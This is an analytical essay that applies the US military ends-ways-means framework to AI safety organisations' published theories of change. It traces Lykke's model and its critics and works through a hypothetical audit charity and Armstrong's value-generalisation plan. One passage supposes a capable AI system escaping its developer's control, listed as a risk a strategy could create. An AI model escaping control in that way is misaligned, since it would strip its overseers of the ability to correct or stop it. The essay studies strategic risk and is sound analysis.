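# Evaluating AI safety theories of change with the ends-ways-means strategy framework

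## What are ends, ways and means, and what is a theory of change?

Ends-ways-means is a framework the US military uses to make and judge strategies. It splits a strategy into the outcomes it aims at (the ends), the actions meant to produce them (the ways) and the resources those actions require (the means). A mismatch between the three counts as risk.

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Many organisations in the field publish their strategies, often calling them "theories of change". The ends-ways-means framework was designed for military strategy, and whether it is useful for judging these documents is an open question.

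### Theories of change

A theory of change is an account of the causal steps by which an organisation expects its activities to achieve its final goal. In the usual example, a charity hands out mosquito nets, families sleep under them, fewer people catch malaria and fewer die. Any step can fail (a family may leave its net in a cupboard), and writing the steps down shows where to check for failures.

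*Nailing the basics*, a guide from Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, gives the standard case for writing a theory of change. A business with a bad idea loses money and closes, but a charity with a bad idea can keep operating for years. Donors should therefore ask for the causal chain before they give, and should find the step that the rest depends on. Charity Entrepreneurship admits that its own website had no theory of change until it published the guide.

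Two of the faults they warn about will come up repeatedly in AI safety. One is leaving out the steps between an output and its benefit, as when a research group plans only to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. For a publication to improve anyone's life, someone still has to read it, believe it and act differently. The other is packing two outcomes into a single step, as in "government introduces and enforces regulation", which makes it easy to forget that a government can introduce regulation without enforcing it.

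AI safety organisations have a stronger reason than most charities to explain how they expect their work to help, because their feedback is worse. A malaria charity can count cases, but a group trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has nothing comparable to count. A year could pass without a catastrophe whether the group's work was excellent or useless, so donors, recruits and critics have to judge its argument instead. AI companies also need to explain why building a technology they describe as dangerous should make anyone safer.

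The organisations fall into three kinds. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and their safety plans rely largely on systems they build themselves. A second kind wants governments to regulate, slow or halt that work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out strategies a country might follow and the research each would need, comes from this part of the field. Research, evaluation and training bodies study how AI systems go wrong, test them, or teach people to do this work. The most important difference here is who controls the resources each plan needs. A developer already owns much of the computing power its plan calls for, while a campaign group depends on a legislature it does not control.

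Theories of change tend to give little detail about means. The template in Charity Entrepreneurship's guide has a single heading for "inputs / activities", and its suggested entry, "distribute bednets", is an activity. The entry leaves out the money, lorries and staff, and the guide advises omitting obvious inputs to keep the diagram tight. This is probably harmless for a bednet charity, but if an organisation's plan needs a treaty, or access to another company's unreleased model, a good deal of the doubt about the plan concerns its inputs.

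### What Lykke meant by the three words

The definitions come from Arthur F. Lykke Jr., a colonel who taught at the US Army War College, the Army's school for future senior leaders. His chapter "Toward an Understanding of Military Strategy", which Cerami and Holcomb reprinted in their *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy* (2001), gives the equation Strategy = Ends + Ways + Means.

| Part | Lykke's definition | Military version | For a mosquito-net charity |
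|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | "Objectives towards which one strives" | Military objectives | Fewer deaths from malaria |
| Ways | "Course of action" | Military strategic concepts | Handing out nets and teaching people to use them |
| Means | "Instruments by which some end can be achieved" | Military resources | Money, nets, staff, transport |

Lykke used "military objective" to mean a specific task that armed force could accomplish, such as deterring aggression, defending the homeland or restoring lost territory. He knew that such objectives can be hard to set, because they ultimately come from national policy, and policy guidance is sometimes vague or contradictory.

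A strategic concept is a general method of using force, such as basing troops abroad near a likely enemy, holding reserves at home, or making a show of force. Lykke warned readers against calling a concept a strategy. "Forward defence", for example, does not specify what one is defending or with what resources.

The third term, means, needed the most argument. Lykke expected some readers to accept that a strategy needs resources but deny that resources are *part* of it. He replied that a planner who leaves them out may end up with a plan nobody can carry out. He also saw the opposite failure, in which planners argue about weapons and troop numbers and forget what these are for. A strategy for use now has to work with the resources available, but a long-range strategy may call for forces that do not exist yet, in which case it is also a demand that someone create them.

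Lykke's worked example is the Carter Doctrine, President Carter's declaration that the United States would repel any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf, by force if necessary. Lykke first identified an implied aim, access to oil, and turned it into military tasks such as keeping the Strait of Hormuz open and defending key oil fields, refineries and ports. As the way, he tried a rapid deployment force sent from reserves. He then asked whether the country had enough aircraft and ships to move such a force, and noted that getting them might take years. He concluded that, in the short run, it might be wiser to change the way and station more forces in the region beforehand. Ideally, someone reading an AI safety plan would do the same, treating a shortage of means as a reason to look for a different way to reach the same end.

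Lykke thought the equation would work for any type of strategy, including political and economic strategy. Anyone who applies it to AI safety relies on that claim, which he did little to support. *Rethinking Strategy* (Webb, 2019), a master's thesis by an Army major, is apparently the first archival history of the model. Webb points out that Lykke made the same claim to the Senate without explaining how the scheme would work outside military affairs.

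### From a dream to doctrine

Lykke described how the model originated in a War College podcast, Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt's *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (2020). He had come to Carlisle as an Asia-Pacific specialist, and within weeks his department head proposed putting him in charge of teaching strategy. He spent about a year in the library and at guest lectures, where he noticed that the speakers disagreed about what "strategy" meant. Admirals wanted a maritime strategy, which amounted to having 600 ships. A few weeks later, a Marine general described an amphibious strategy that also required ships.

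Lykke then dreamed of a three-legged stool labelled "military strategy", with an American eagle, "national security", on top. The legs were objectives, concepts and resources. In a second picture, part of the resources leg was missing and the stool tilted. Lykke got up at two in the morning and sketched it. He renamed the legs ends, ways and means because his father, a teacher, had always told him to make things simple. In the published version, the angle of the tilt represents risk.

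In the chapter, Lykke credits General Maxwell Taylor, who he says described strategy as consisting of objectives, ways and means on a visit to the college in 1981. Webb found no record of that visit, although the college kept full files on other speakers from that academic year. He did find the transcript of a talk Taylor gave there in 1970, in which Taylor took a different view of strategy. The dream seems the better-attested source, if only because Lykke kept recounting it. Lykke added ways to the older pairing of ends and means, which Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, discusses at length.

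Lykke came to present the model in Washington largely by chance. Late in 1986 an aide to Sam Nunn, the incoming chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Carlisle and wanted to hear only about strategy, so the dean called Lykke in to give his talk. Lykke gave it to the committee on 13 January 1987. He had a prominent place in a series of sixteen panels, immediately after the former national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Lykke remembered the day as a success, and he could now say that he had testified to the Senate as an expert. Webb read the transcript and got a different impression. The witnesses from the three other military colleges each disputed the model, and nobody on the thirteen later panels used it as a basis for discussion.

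In May 1989, *Military Review*, an Army professional journal, published Lykke's "Defining Military Strategy" as its cover story and redrew the stool as a Greek temple. It had rejected essentially the same article in 1981. Lykke said that *Parameters*, the War College's own journal, had also rejected it, and that its editors did not accept the model or regard him as an authority on strategy.

The three terms then spread well beyond the Army. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0*, the doctrine for planning across the services, describes planning as deciding how (ways) to use military capabilities (means) to achieve objectives (ends). Their *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, Strategy* (2018) covers how the three relate in its guidance on national-level military strategy, and the National War College's *A National Security Strategy Primer* (2018) teaches its own model for relating them. A commentary from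 the National Defense University describes the scheme as common shorthand in officer education but notes that it has recently been sharply criticized. Webb observes that the joint manuals do not cite Lykke. The manuals surround the terms with quotations from Sun Tzu and Clausewitz, which makes the scheme look much older than its late Cold War origin.

### Circumstance or merit

Webb's main conclusion is that the model gained acceptance because of Lykke's position and the timing, and that its soundness mattered little.

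The best evidence is the course reader, *Military Strategy: Theory and Application*, which Lykke edited throughout the 1980s with full control over its contents. The 1982 edition opened with four writers on the history of strategic thought, several of whom contradicted him, and placed his own articles after theirs. By 1989 he had removed all four and his own work came first. He told Webb that a Marine on the faculty had suggested the new order. Lykke also stayed at the college as a civilian professor after leaving the Army in 1984, while the students, staff and commandants kept changing. He recalled that when the head of the Army's Military History Institute complained to the commandant that the college was teaching strategy wrongly, the commandant looked at Lykke, who was shaking his head, and announced that they would teach it "Art's way".

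The timing also helped. The Army of the 1980s was preparing to protect Gulf oil and to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger declared that the country should commit troops only with clearly defined objectives and the forces needed to achieve them. An officer who took Weinberger at his word could treat the ends and means as settled and concentrate on the ways. AI safety organisations cannot do this, because they disagree about the ends and many are short of means.

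Webb argues convincingly about how the model came to dominate teaching in Carlisle, but his account of what followed is weaker. He began as a critic of the model, and his research largely stops in 1989, well before the joint publications he quotes, so he cannot show why later doctrine writers kept the words "ends", "ways" and "means". One possible reason is that people remember them. In the second half of the podcast, Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt's *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)* (2020), Mark Duckenfield, who then chaired Lykke's old department, doubted that any student graduated without knowing the stool, and said that classes liked to give their teachers uneven stools as presents. Lykke, who died in November 2021 according to War Room, told critics that he had never meant the model to be the last word.

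A tool with a poor pedigree can still be useful, but decades of official use are then weak evidence that it works. The case for applying it to a new field has to rest on what people learn by using it there.

### Earlier applications to AI safety

A web search and a search of research preprints in December 2026 found no earlier work that systematically applies ends-ways-means to AI safety organisations. These searches could easily have missed something, such as an officer's coursework.

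Some work comes close to an ends-ways-means analysis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a US national project that races to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It says such a project would probably aim for a military advantage large enough to effectively take over the world. The paper opposes the idea, but it asks what the relatively safe version of the strategy would be, and whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would be sufficient. Those questions are about whether a way reaches an end. *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, suggests describing a state of "existential security", working out what conditions would be sufficient for it, and then asking how to get closer. It also suggests collecting stories in which AI goes well and working out how they could come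 true.

The readings of individual strategies in the following sections are therefore new. Each gives the date of the document it is based on, because organisations in this field often revise their plans.

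## How do you break a published strategy into ends, ways and means?

To apply the framework to a published strategy, a reader sorts the text into ends, ways and means, links them and then tests the links. Military writers explain how strategists can do this with their own drafts. It is harder for an outsider, because organisations rarely use the three headings and often put an aim, an activity and a budget in the same sentence.

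The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the documents and note their dates.
2. List the ends, separating the final end (the outcome the organisation wants for its own sake) from the intermediate ends that should lead to it.
3. Beside each end, write the ways that the organisation expects to produce it.
4. Beside each way, write the means it needs and the means the organisation has or can expect to get.
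5. Test the result for suitability, feasibility and acceptability.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Strategy* (2018) uses a slightly different order: planners analyse the situation, define the ends, develop the means, design the ways, and then assess risks and costs. Means probably come before ways because a government planner can find out what forces exist and then ask what they could do. Someone reading a finished document should identify the ways before the means, because they can't judge whether eight staff are enough without knowing what the staff will do.

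### Sorting the text

The best starting point is a document in which the organisation tries to explain how its work leads to its goal. Sometimes the explanation is spread over a policy, a blog post and an essay by the chief executive. The reader then needs all of them and should note when each was written, because a promise from 2023 and a budget from 2026 may not have been part of the same plan.

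Ends are the hardest part to identify. Harry Yarger of the Army War College argues in *Strategic Theory for the 21st Century* (2006) that they also matter most, because good methods and ample resources are useless if the objective is wrong. To find the real objective, he suggests asking of each candidate, "in order to do what?" If a research group's stated goal is to publish ten papers, the answer might be "to give developers better safety tests", and asking again might produce "to stop them releasing dangerous models". When there is no further answer, the last one is the final end, and those before it are intermediate ends or ways.

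Yarger uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a cautionary example. He lists three American objectives: to defeat the Iraqi armed forces, to remove Saddam Hussein and to establish a democratic government. He thinks the third should have been the focus. Leaders gave most of their attention to the first, and they seem to have presumed that the others would follow from it. He adds that people drift towards objectives they can specify precisely. AI safety organisations face the same temptation, since it is much easier to plan a number of papers than a reduction in extinction risk.

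The same item can be an end for one organisation and a way for another. A grant-maker might fund research as a way of making AI safer, while the laboratory that takes the grant treats the research as its end. The reader should classify each item from the standpoint of the organisation that published the strategy.

For the ways, Yarger asks who does what, where, when, how and why, but many theories of change give only the "what". The development think tank ODI (2015) says a useful theory of change tries to unpack the "black box of causality" between inputs, outputs and outcomes, and that explanation belongs in the ways column. If the organisation hasn't said how it will reach an end, the reader should leave the space blank, because filling it with a plausible guess would mean assessing the reader's own plan.

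Yarger's rule of thumb is that means can usually be quantified, at least roughly, and need no verb. Diplomacy is a way and diplomats are a means. "Build a larger force" is a way, while the force itself, or the money to build it, is a means. He distrusts intangible resources such as national will because they often turn out to be mislabeled objectives or ways. A plan that lists "political will" among its resources deserves the same suspicion, since creating that will may be the hardest part of the plan.

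Means also include authorities, or permissions to act. A later note with the same title, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Strategy* (2019), lists them alongside resources as means of an institution's strategy. In AI safety, an authority could be the right to examine a model before its release or the power to stop the release. The table should record who controls each means and how much of it there is.

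### The three tests

Once the table is full, Yarger advises working backwards through it to check whether the resources are adequate for the concepts, whether the concepts would achieve the objectives, and whether achieving the objectives would serve the interest behind them. He and the Joint Chiefs group such questions into three tests.

**Suitability** is whether the ways would achieve the ends. This depends on two links, from the ways to the intermediate ends and from the intermediate ends to the final end, and a plan can pass on one and fail on the other. A way can also defeat its own end. Yarger's example is the German plan of 1914, which required a quick defeat of France and sent the army through Belgium to achieve it. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and entered the war, which ruled out the quick defeat.

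**Feasibility** is about whether the means are enough to carry out the ways. Yarger asks only whether the available resources are enough. In their 2018 note, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also ask whether the state could obtain means it lacks, whether resources and popular support would last long enough, and whether the effort would endanger more important ends.

**Acceptability** is whether the losses a strategy causes are tolerable. Yarger counts casualties, money and insecurity, at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs also consider the state's values, its partners' interests and even its leaders' personal goals. Both assume a government acting on behalf of its own people. An AI safety organisation has no electorate, and the losses from its plan may fall on people who have never heard of it, so anyone applying this test has to specify whose losses they are counting.

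Yarger considers a strategy invalid if it clearly fails any of the tests, but he expects this to be rare. Most strategies are valid with qualifications, and he treats those qualifications as the measure of risk. The Joint Chiefs tell strategists to modify or replace a strategy if even one answer is "no". An outside reader cannot change the strategy, but can record which link failed and why.

The exact labels don't matter much, since they vary between sources. The Joint Chiefs call the tests the "ilities" and mention that several versions exist. Yarger writes "affordability" for feasibility in one passage. David Jablonsky, in the opening chapter of Bartholomees's *The U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues* (2010), uses "applicability" instead of acceptability. Jablonsky also describes the criteria as part subjective and part objective, which seems right, because feasibility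 can sometimes be calculated but the other two nearly always require judgement.

### Mechanism gaps and resource gaps

A plan has a resource gap when one of its stated ways needs more means than the organisation has or can expect. It has a mechanism gap when no stated way explains how a stated end would come about. You can tell them apart by imagining that the organisation had unlimited amounts of every resource its plan calls for. The plan has only a resource gap if the end would then follow, and a mechanism gap if the plan still doesn't explain why it would.

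A hypothetical charity wants to prevent dangerous releases of AI models by auditing them. Six developers each release four models a year, for a total of 24. Each audit takes half a staff-year, so auditing every release would take 12 staff-years annually. The charity has 8 staff-years, enough for 16 audits, so 8 releases go unaudited.

That is a resource gap, and the charity could close it in several ways. It could change the means by hiring people to do the other four staff-years of work. It could change the way by shortening each audit to a third of a staff-year, which would let the existing staff cover all 24 releases, though shorter audits might miss more. Or it could change the end by auditing only four of the six developers. According to the Joint Chiefs' 2018 note, planners may have to change, limit or delay the ends when the means fall short.

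Now suppose a donor pays for the extra staff and the charity audits every release. It finds that one model is dangerous and tells the developer, which releases the model anyway. Nothing in the plan obliges a developer to act on an audit, and doubling the staff again would improve the reports without changing that. Asking "in order to do what?" would have exposed the problem at the start. The charity audits models in order to find dangerous ones, and finds them in order to prevent their release, but its plan doesn't explain how finding a dangerous model would prevent its release.

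Authority counts as a means, but the charity's lack of authority over developers is a shortage of means only if its plan includes a way that needs that authority. If the plan includes blocking any release that fails an audit, and the charity has no legal power to do so, it knows what power it needs and has to obtain it. If the plan goes from audit to prevention without saying how one leads to the other, it is missing a way, and the charity still has to decide what it would do with a bad result.

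Filling a mechanism gap usually creates new demands for means. The charity might ask developers to sign contracts promising to delay any model that fails, which would require lawyers and a reason for developers to sign. Or it might campaign for a law, which a legislature would have to pass. A donor who considered only the staffing shortage would miss most of the means the plan needs.

A plan with a mechanism gap may still succeed. Developers might act on the audits voluntarily, out of conscience or fear of being sued, but judging how likely that is would require separate evidence. In a middle case, the organisation states a way that may not work. If the charity planned to publish its audits so that bad publicity would make developers hold back, it would have a mechanism, but its suitability would be in doubt. The reader would want to know how developers had reacted to bad publicity before.

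### A real text: Armstrong on value generalisation

Stuart Armstrong, who researches alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), published a theory of change in two posts. The second, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), was published on 31 August 2026 and contains the practical part of the plan. Armstrong wants to teach AI systems to extend human values to situations that nobody had in mind when defining those values. For example, an AI that has been told to avoid human suffering has to work out what "suffering" should cover when the world changes. It cannot drop the concept the way scientists dropped vitalism when it stopped being useful.

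Armstrong divides the problem into three components. The AI has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values, work out which features of the situation should guide its decision, and make a good decision, then criticise and improve that decision using outside feedback. The project would solve each component, demonstrate the solutions on toy problems and combine them in what he calls a prealigned model.

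| End | Stated ways | Stated means | Missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working methods for value generalisation | Study how humans generalise; solve the three components; test against benchmarks | Investment or grants, a small research team, small to medium computing power | Amounts and dates |
| AI safety researchers have the methods | None in detail | None | How to share methods that may have to stay secret |
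| Prealigned models are generally available | Found a company; sell the models if that is safe | Investment; intellectual property | Staff and money for building and selling a product |
| Dangerous results stay unused | An independent ethics board owns the intellectual property and can block its use | Legal ownership; staff and investors who care about safety | Whether the board could stop staff from leaving |
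| AI alignment, or a big step towards it | Make sure the first AIs that generalise well are aligned; sell or license the research to a trustworthy body | None beyond the above | Who the trustworthy body is; why other developers would follow |

Armstrong uses the headings from Charity Entrepreneurship's template: inputs and activities, outputs, intermediate outcomes, and impact. Under "inputs and activities" he lists money, people and computing power but no activities, so the reader has to find the ways under his other headings and in the rest of the post. He also lists "an increase in AI capabilities" under impact, as one result of success. He calls this unfortunate and plainly doesn't want it for its own sake, so an ends-ways-means reading treats it as a downside to weigh in the acceptability test rather than as an end.

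The feasibility test is inconclusive because "small" is vague and the post gives no figure for what the work requires, so the two can't be compared the way the audit charity's 12 staff-years could be compared with 8. The post's "Plan, milestones, and assumption checks" section has no dates, although Armstrong argues elsewhere in the post that timing is crucial and that the research should come early, while models are weaker and easier to control. He intends to set benchmarks for each later step during the first phase of the programme.

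The clearest mechanism gap is in the second row. One intermediate outcome is that AI safety researchers get the methods, and Armstrong would share the partial successes even if the approach failed. But he prefers a company to an academic programme because a company can more easily keep the research private. If the research works, he argues, it will make AI more capable as well as better aligned, so the project cannot count on publishing it. He might show it to a few researchers in confidence, but the post describes no such arrangement, and outsiders who never see the methods can neither check nor use them.

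Armstrong does describe a mechanism for keeping dangerous results off the market, an ethics board, but he doubts that it is enough. It solves the problem "in the formal sense", he writes, "which means that it doesn't really solve it". The board's power is only theoretical if the staff are ready to move to a partner organisation and continue the work there, and he cites OpenAI's experience as evidence. He doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself. His remedy is to let the board order a "pivot to immediate profit", in which the company would give up the dangerous research and make money from ideas it had rejected as irrelevant to alignment. This would give investors a reason to accept a veto, provided that the rejected ideas are worth something. Armstrong thinks they would arguably be worth more, in expectation, than the speculative long-term work. That is a strong assumption,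 and he gives no figures for it.

One assumption affects the tests of feasibility and acceptability in opposite directions. Armstrong believes that current language models lack strong generalisation and will probably never develop it, which is a bold claim about the models of 2026. He says the approach does not depend on this claim, but some of the results do. If he is right, a small company has a real chance of building the first AI that generalises well, but it would be giving AI a dangerous ability it would otherwise lack. If he is wrong, the project adds less danger, as he points out, but companies with far more computing power would probably get there first.

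The largest question is whether solving value generalisation would be enough to produce alignment, which is what the suitability test asks. Armstrong argues that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation, and that a solution is therefore necessary and would make alignment much easier. But it may not be sufficient. He acknowledges that much of his case rests on judgement. He calls the post "a bit light" on probabilities and says the crux is whether it makes sense to treat all these problems as one. He proposes to find out by attempting the project and seeing whether it succeeds quickly or turns out to be several unconnected problems. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it gives a funder little evidence to use beforehand.

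### Judging a plan by its documents

These findings apply only to the published text, and the organisation's actual plan may be better or worse. The US National Defense Strategy, for example, is a classified document with an unclassified summary, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain in their 2019 note, so the procedure might find gaps in the summary that the full version fills. Yarger observes that states rarely write down their grand strategy. AI safety organisations also have reasons to withhold parts of their plans. A developer would be foolish to publish exactly how it protects its models from theft, and a campaign group will not name the legislators it expects to give way. If Armstrong founds his company, it will presumably publish less than he does now.

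Funding distorts documents in a different way. Many donors in international development demand an explicit and credible theory of change before they support a project, according to Cieslik and Leeuwis, and ODI found that asking for one had become standard etiquette in meetings. An author whose budget depends on the document has a reason to make the causal chain look complete, whether or not anyone at the organisation follows it. This evidence comes from aid work, but funding probably has much the same effect in AI safety. Armstrong is also looking for investment or grants, so his post is partly a pitch, though an unusually frank one. Documents can also be poor through neglect. Charity Entrepreneurship report that non-profits very commonly have no public theory of change or a poor one, so having a poor one hardly sets an organisation apart.

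Organisations also change how they describe strategy. The Joint Chiefs' two notes are both titled *Strategy* and appeared less than twenty months apart. The first describes strategy through five elements, beginning with an analysis of the situation, and the second through four questions, beginning with the ends. A reference to "the Joint Chiefs' *Strategy*" without a date could therefore mean either. The later note describes military strategies as perishable and recommends that each state the period or event for which it is meant to last.

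A finding should be a claim about a dated document. For example, "The post of 31 August 2026 does not explain how researchers would get the methods" is accurate, but "Armstrong has no plan for sharing the methods" goes beyond the evidence. Before drawing the stronger conclusion, a reader can check the organisation's other publications, compare its budget and recent hires with the plan, or ask the organisation.

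If an organisation doesn't mention something in its published strategy, that is still some evidence that it doesn't have it, but the evidence is weaker the more the organisation would lose by disclosing it. If the audit charity had contracts that obliged developers to delay dangerous models, it would have strong reason to tell donors, so their absence from its theory of change suggests that it has none. A developer's silence about its security arrangements suggests very little, because a developer with excellent security would be just as quiet.

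## How does a gap become a risk, and can it be measured?

Lykke treated a gap and a risk as much the same thing. The angle of his tilting stool stands for risk, which he defines in his chapter in Cerami and Holcomb as the possibility of loss or damage, or of not achieving an objective. He says the military has a duty to work out how much risk a strategy carries and to tell civilian leaders about it "clearly and forcefully", but he doesn't explain how to measure the risk.

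### The equation is not arithmetic

The equation doesn't help with measurement, because nobody can add its terms. ML Cavanaugh, an Army strategist writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the units of war are as different as bombs and bandages, and that a number of rifles doesn't convert into a sense of security. He still thinks the model is useful for checking whether the means are enough, such as working out how much fuel a tank needs to reach Timbuktu.

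The equation and the stool are also inconsistent. In a sum, a large term makes up for a small one, which implies that a country could make up for having no objective by buying more tanks. A stool tilts if one leg is too long or too short, which is closer to what Lykke meant.

Jacqueline Whitt, a War College professor writing in War Room, treats both as metaphors and encourages strategists to stretch them. She asks, for instance, whether risk is the empty space below a short leg or a shim that steadies the stool. She says the college now defines strategy as the "alignment" of ends, ways and means, "informed by risk". Under that definition, the strategist considers risk while aligning the three, whereas for Lykke risk was the misalignment itself.

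### Scoring the imbalance

*Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, argues that Lykke gives planners no clear guidance on how to identify, measure or reduce risk. It proposes dividing risk into three mismatches.

| Type of risk | Mismatch between | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | Ends and means | Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union |
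| Design | Ends and ways | Athens trying to wear down Sparta with coastal raids |
| Menu | Ways and means | France between the wars, with more commitments than its army could meet |

Menu risk corresponds to a resource gap, and a mechanism gap is an extreme case of design risk. Aspirational risk can run in either direction. An organisation with more means than its ends require may adopt new ends to use the surplus, which soldiers call mission creep.

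The article gives total risk as |E − M| + |E − W| + |W − M|. According to a note, this formula weights the three mismatches equally and assumes they don't interact. The second assumption can't hold if E, W and M are numbers on a common scale, because the largest difference always equals the sum of the other two. For example, values of 9, 5 and 2 give differences of 7, 4 and 3.

In practice, the planner scores a list of factors that might narrow the gap, such as borrowing resources from allies or postponing some objectives, instead of using this formula. A likely factor scores 1, an uncertain one 0 and an unlikely one −1. With ten factors, a total of 7 or more means the risk is "almost non-existent", and −7 or less means it is "dangerous".

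The list is a useful prompt, but the total can badly mislead. Suppose nine factors are likely and the tenth, which the whole plan depends on, is unlikely. The plan scores 8, which counts as "almost non-existent" risk. The method also counts possible remedies without measuring the gap they have to close, so a plan that is four people short could get the same score as one that is four thousand short.

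### Probability and consequence

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 2-19 Strategy* (2019) instead defines risk as "the probability and consequence of an event causing harm to something valued". Their 2018 note gives the example of attacking a nuclear-armed country. Retaliation would do enormous damage, but the risk is much less severe if retaliation is very unlikely.

For a formal method, the 2019 note refers readers to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Risk Analysis*. The 2016 edition, since replaced, set out a common procedure and vocabulary for the whole Department of Defense. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making* harshly criticizes the manual, arguing that only one axiom in its 49 pages is worth keeping. That axiom, "Accept no unnecessary risk", is of little use until someone has worked out which risks are necessary.

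An imbalance is one reason a strategy might fail, while the probability of failure covers every cause. Luck and an opponent's unexpected actions also affect the outcome, so an unbalanced plan can succeed and a balanced one can fail. James Holcomb, who wrote the chapter after Lykke's in the same guide, defines strategic risk as the probability of failing to achieve an objective at an acceptable cost, and shortly afterwards as the degree to which objectives, concepts and resources are out of balance. He admits that the second definition is incomplete because it doesn't include a way to measure the imbalance.

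In Holcomb's example, the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had a clear objective (to get the missiles out of Cuba) and adequate means. He had six main options, from doing nothing to invading, and the risk depended on which one he chose. An invasion might have removed the missiles but also started a nuclear war, which is a different kind of danger from failing to remove them.

In their 2018 note, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define risks *to* a strategy as things that could make it fail, especially false assumptions, and risks *from* a strategy as the additional threats and harms that carrying it out would create. The 2019 note also distinguishes costs from risks, defining costs as the losses a planner expects even if everything goes to plan. By that definition, the increase in AI capabilities that Armstrong regrets is a cost of his project, since he expects it if the project succeeds.

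The tilt of the stool represents only risk to the strategy, not risk from it. Suppose a company plans to build a very capable AI system and use it for safety research. The research might come too late, which is a risk to the strategy. The system might also escape the company's control, or rivals might speed up in response, which are risks from the strategy. Buying more computing power would reduce the first risk but could increase the others, so a plan whose ends, ways and means match perfectly may be more dangerous than one that is short of money. A campaign for a ban also carries both kinds of risk, because it might fail, or it might succeed and drive the work to countries with weaker oversight.

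The US military has found it hard to measure even the risk to its own strategies. In the 1990s its strategy required it to be able to win two major wars at nearly the same time. Commanders graded the readiness of their own units, and staff combined the grades into an overall assessment. Holcomb notes that commanders don't like to report that their units are unready, and that detail is lost as the grades move up. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the risk of also fighting in Korea was rated "moderate" under this system. This meant that US forces might need longer to begin a counter-offensive and might suffer more casualties in the meantime, not that they had a moderate chance of losing. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs later told Congress that they would benefit from better tools. An outsider reading an AI safety plan doesn't have the full access to internal figures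 that they had.

### Four responses to a gap

A planner who finds a gap can lower the ends, change the ways, add means or knowingly accept the risk. Holcomb gives wartime examples of the first three:

- **Lower the ends.** In 1942 the Allies gave up a cross-Channel attack that year and landed in North Africa.
- **Change the ways.** In Kosovo, NATO kept its objective but chose different air targets and let it be known that it was planning for a ground attack.
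- **Add means.** Vietnam is his example of failing to do this, because the government neither called up the reserves nor built enough public support.

Holcomb's own fourth option is to reassess the risk as assumptions fail and new information arrives. Reassessing a risk means changing the estimate, whereas accepting it means keeping the estimate and going ahead anyway. Reassessment takes the least effort and is the easiest response to abuse, since a planner can make a gap disappear by becoming more optimistic. A reader should ask what new information justified the change. Accepting a risk knowingly means writing down the gap and, as Lykke wanted, telling the people in charge about it. The 2018 note adds the more drastic option of abandoning the effort.

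More means do not help close a mechanism gap, as the audit charity in the previous section found. An organisation with such a gap has to find a new way, choose a less ambitious end or accept that the plan may not work.

Lowering the ends is awkward for an organisation that wants to prevent human extinction, because it can't settle for partly preventing it. It can still lower its intermediate ends, for example by trying to make one type of accident less likely. It should then claim only that much for its work.

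### Multiplying the steps

Published plans seldom contain enough data for a real estimate of success, but rough numbers can show which gap matters most. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an audit charity's plan works only if five things happen:

1. Developers let the charity examine their models.
2. The charity recruits enough auditors.
3. The audits identify any dangerous model.
4. The developer holds that model back.
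5. No other developer releases one that is equally dangerous.

If a reader gives each of five steps an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The plan would fail about two times out of three, even though each step is likely to work.

Now suppose the plan has no mechanism for step 4. A developer might hold the model back anyway, so the reader puts the chance at 10% rather than zero. The total falls to about 4%.

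| Case | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| All five steps at 80% | 33% |
| Step 4 at 10% | 4% |
| Step 4 at 10%, and better audits raise step 3 to 95% | 5% |
| Step 4 at 50% because the charity finds a partial mechanism | 20% |

The 10% is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it. A guess of 5% would give 2%, and a guess of 30% would give 12%. But step 4 is the weakest in all three cases, so the reader can be much more confident about where the problem is than about the total. Multiplying also handles a weak step better than the *Australian Army Journal*'s score, in which four good factors would outweigh one bad one.

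Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the steps are correlated and the reader has judged each one in isolation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next government supports audits, and that all five steps succeed if it does and fail if it doesn't. Each step then has an 80% chance, and so does the whole plan, but multiplying would give 33%. The true figure may also be lower than 33% if one step's success makes another's less likely, perhaps because they compete for the same money. Five steps that each have an 80% chance when considered alone can have any joint probability from 0% to 80%. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded avoids this error.

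The same mistake can make a disaster look less likely than it is. If several safety measures back each other up, multiplying their chances of failure assumes that they fail independently, but often one event could defeat them all.

A simple chain also leaves out alternative routes. Either a contract or a law might make the developer hold its model back. If each has a 40% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%, and the plan's overall chance of success rises from 4% to 26%. Holcomb cites the naval theorist J.C. Wylie, who advised strategists to keep several strategies in reserve because an opponent will soon counter a single one. The reserve helps only if its strategies would fail for different reasons, so a contract and a law are poor backups for each other if the same lobbying could stop both.

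Finally, a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting its steps too finely. If the critic splits each of the five steps in two and gives all ten parts an 80% chance, the total drops from 33% to 11%, although the plan hasn't changed. Two equal halves of an 80% step should get about 89% each, but few people would think to choose that number. A defender can do the reverse by merging several doubtful steps into one and giving it 80%. Comparing the totals of two plans is therefore fair only if their steps are about equally detailed.

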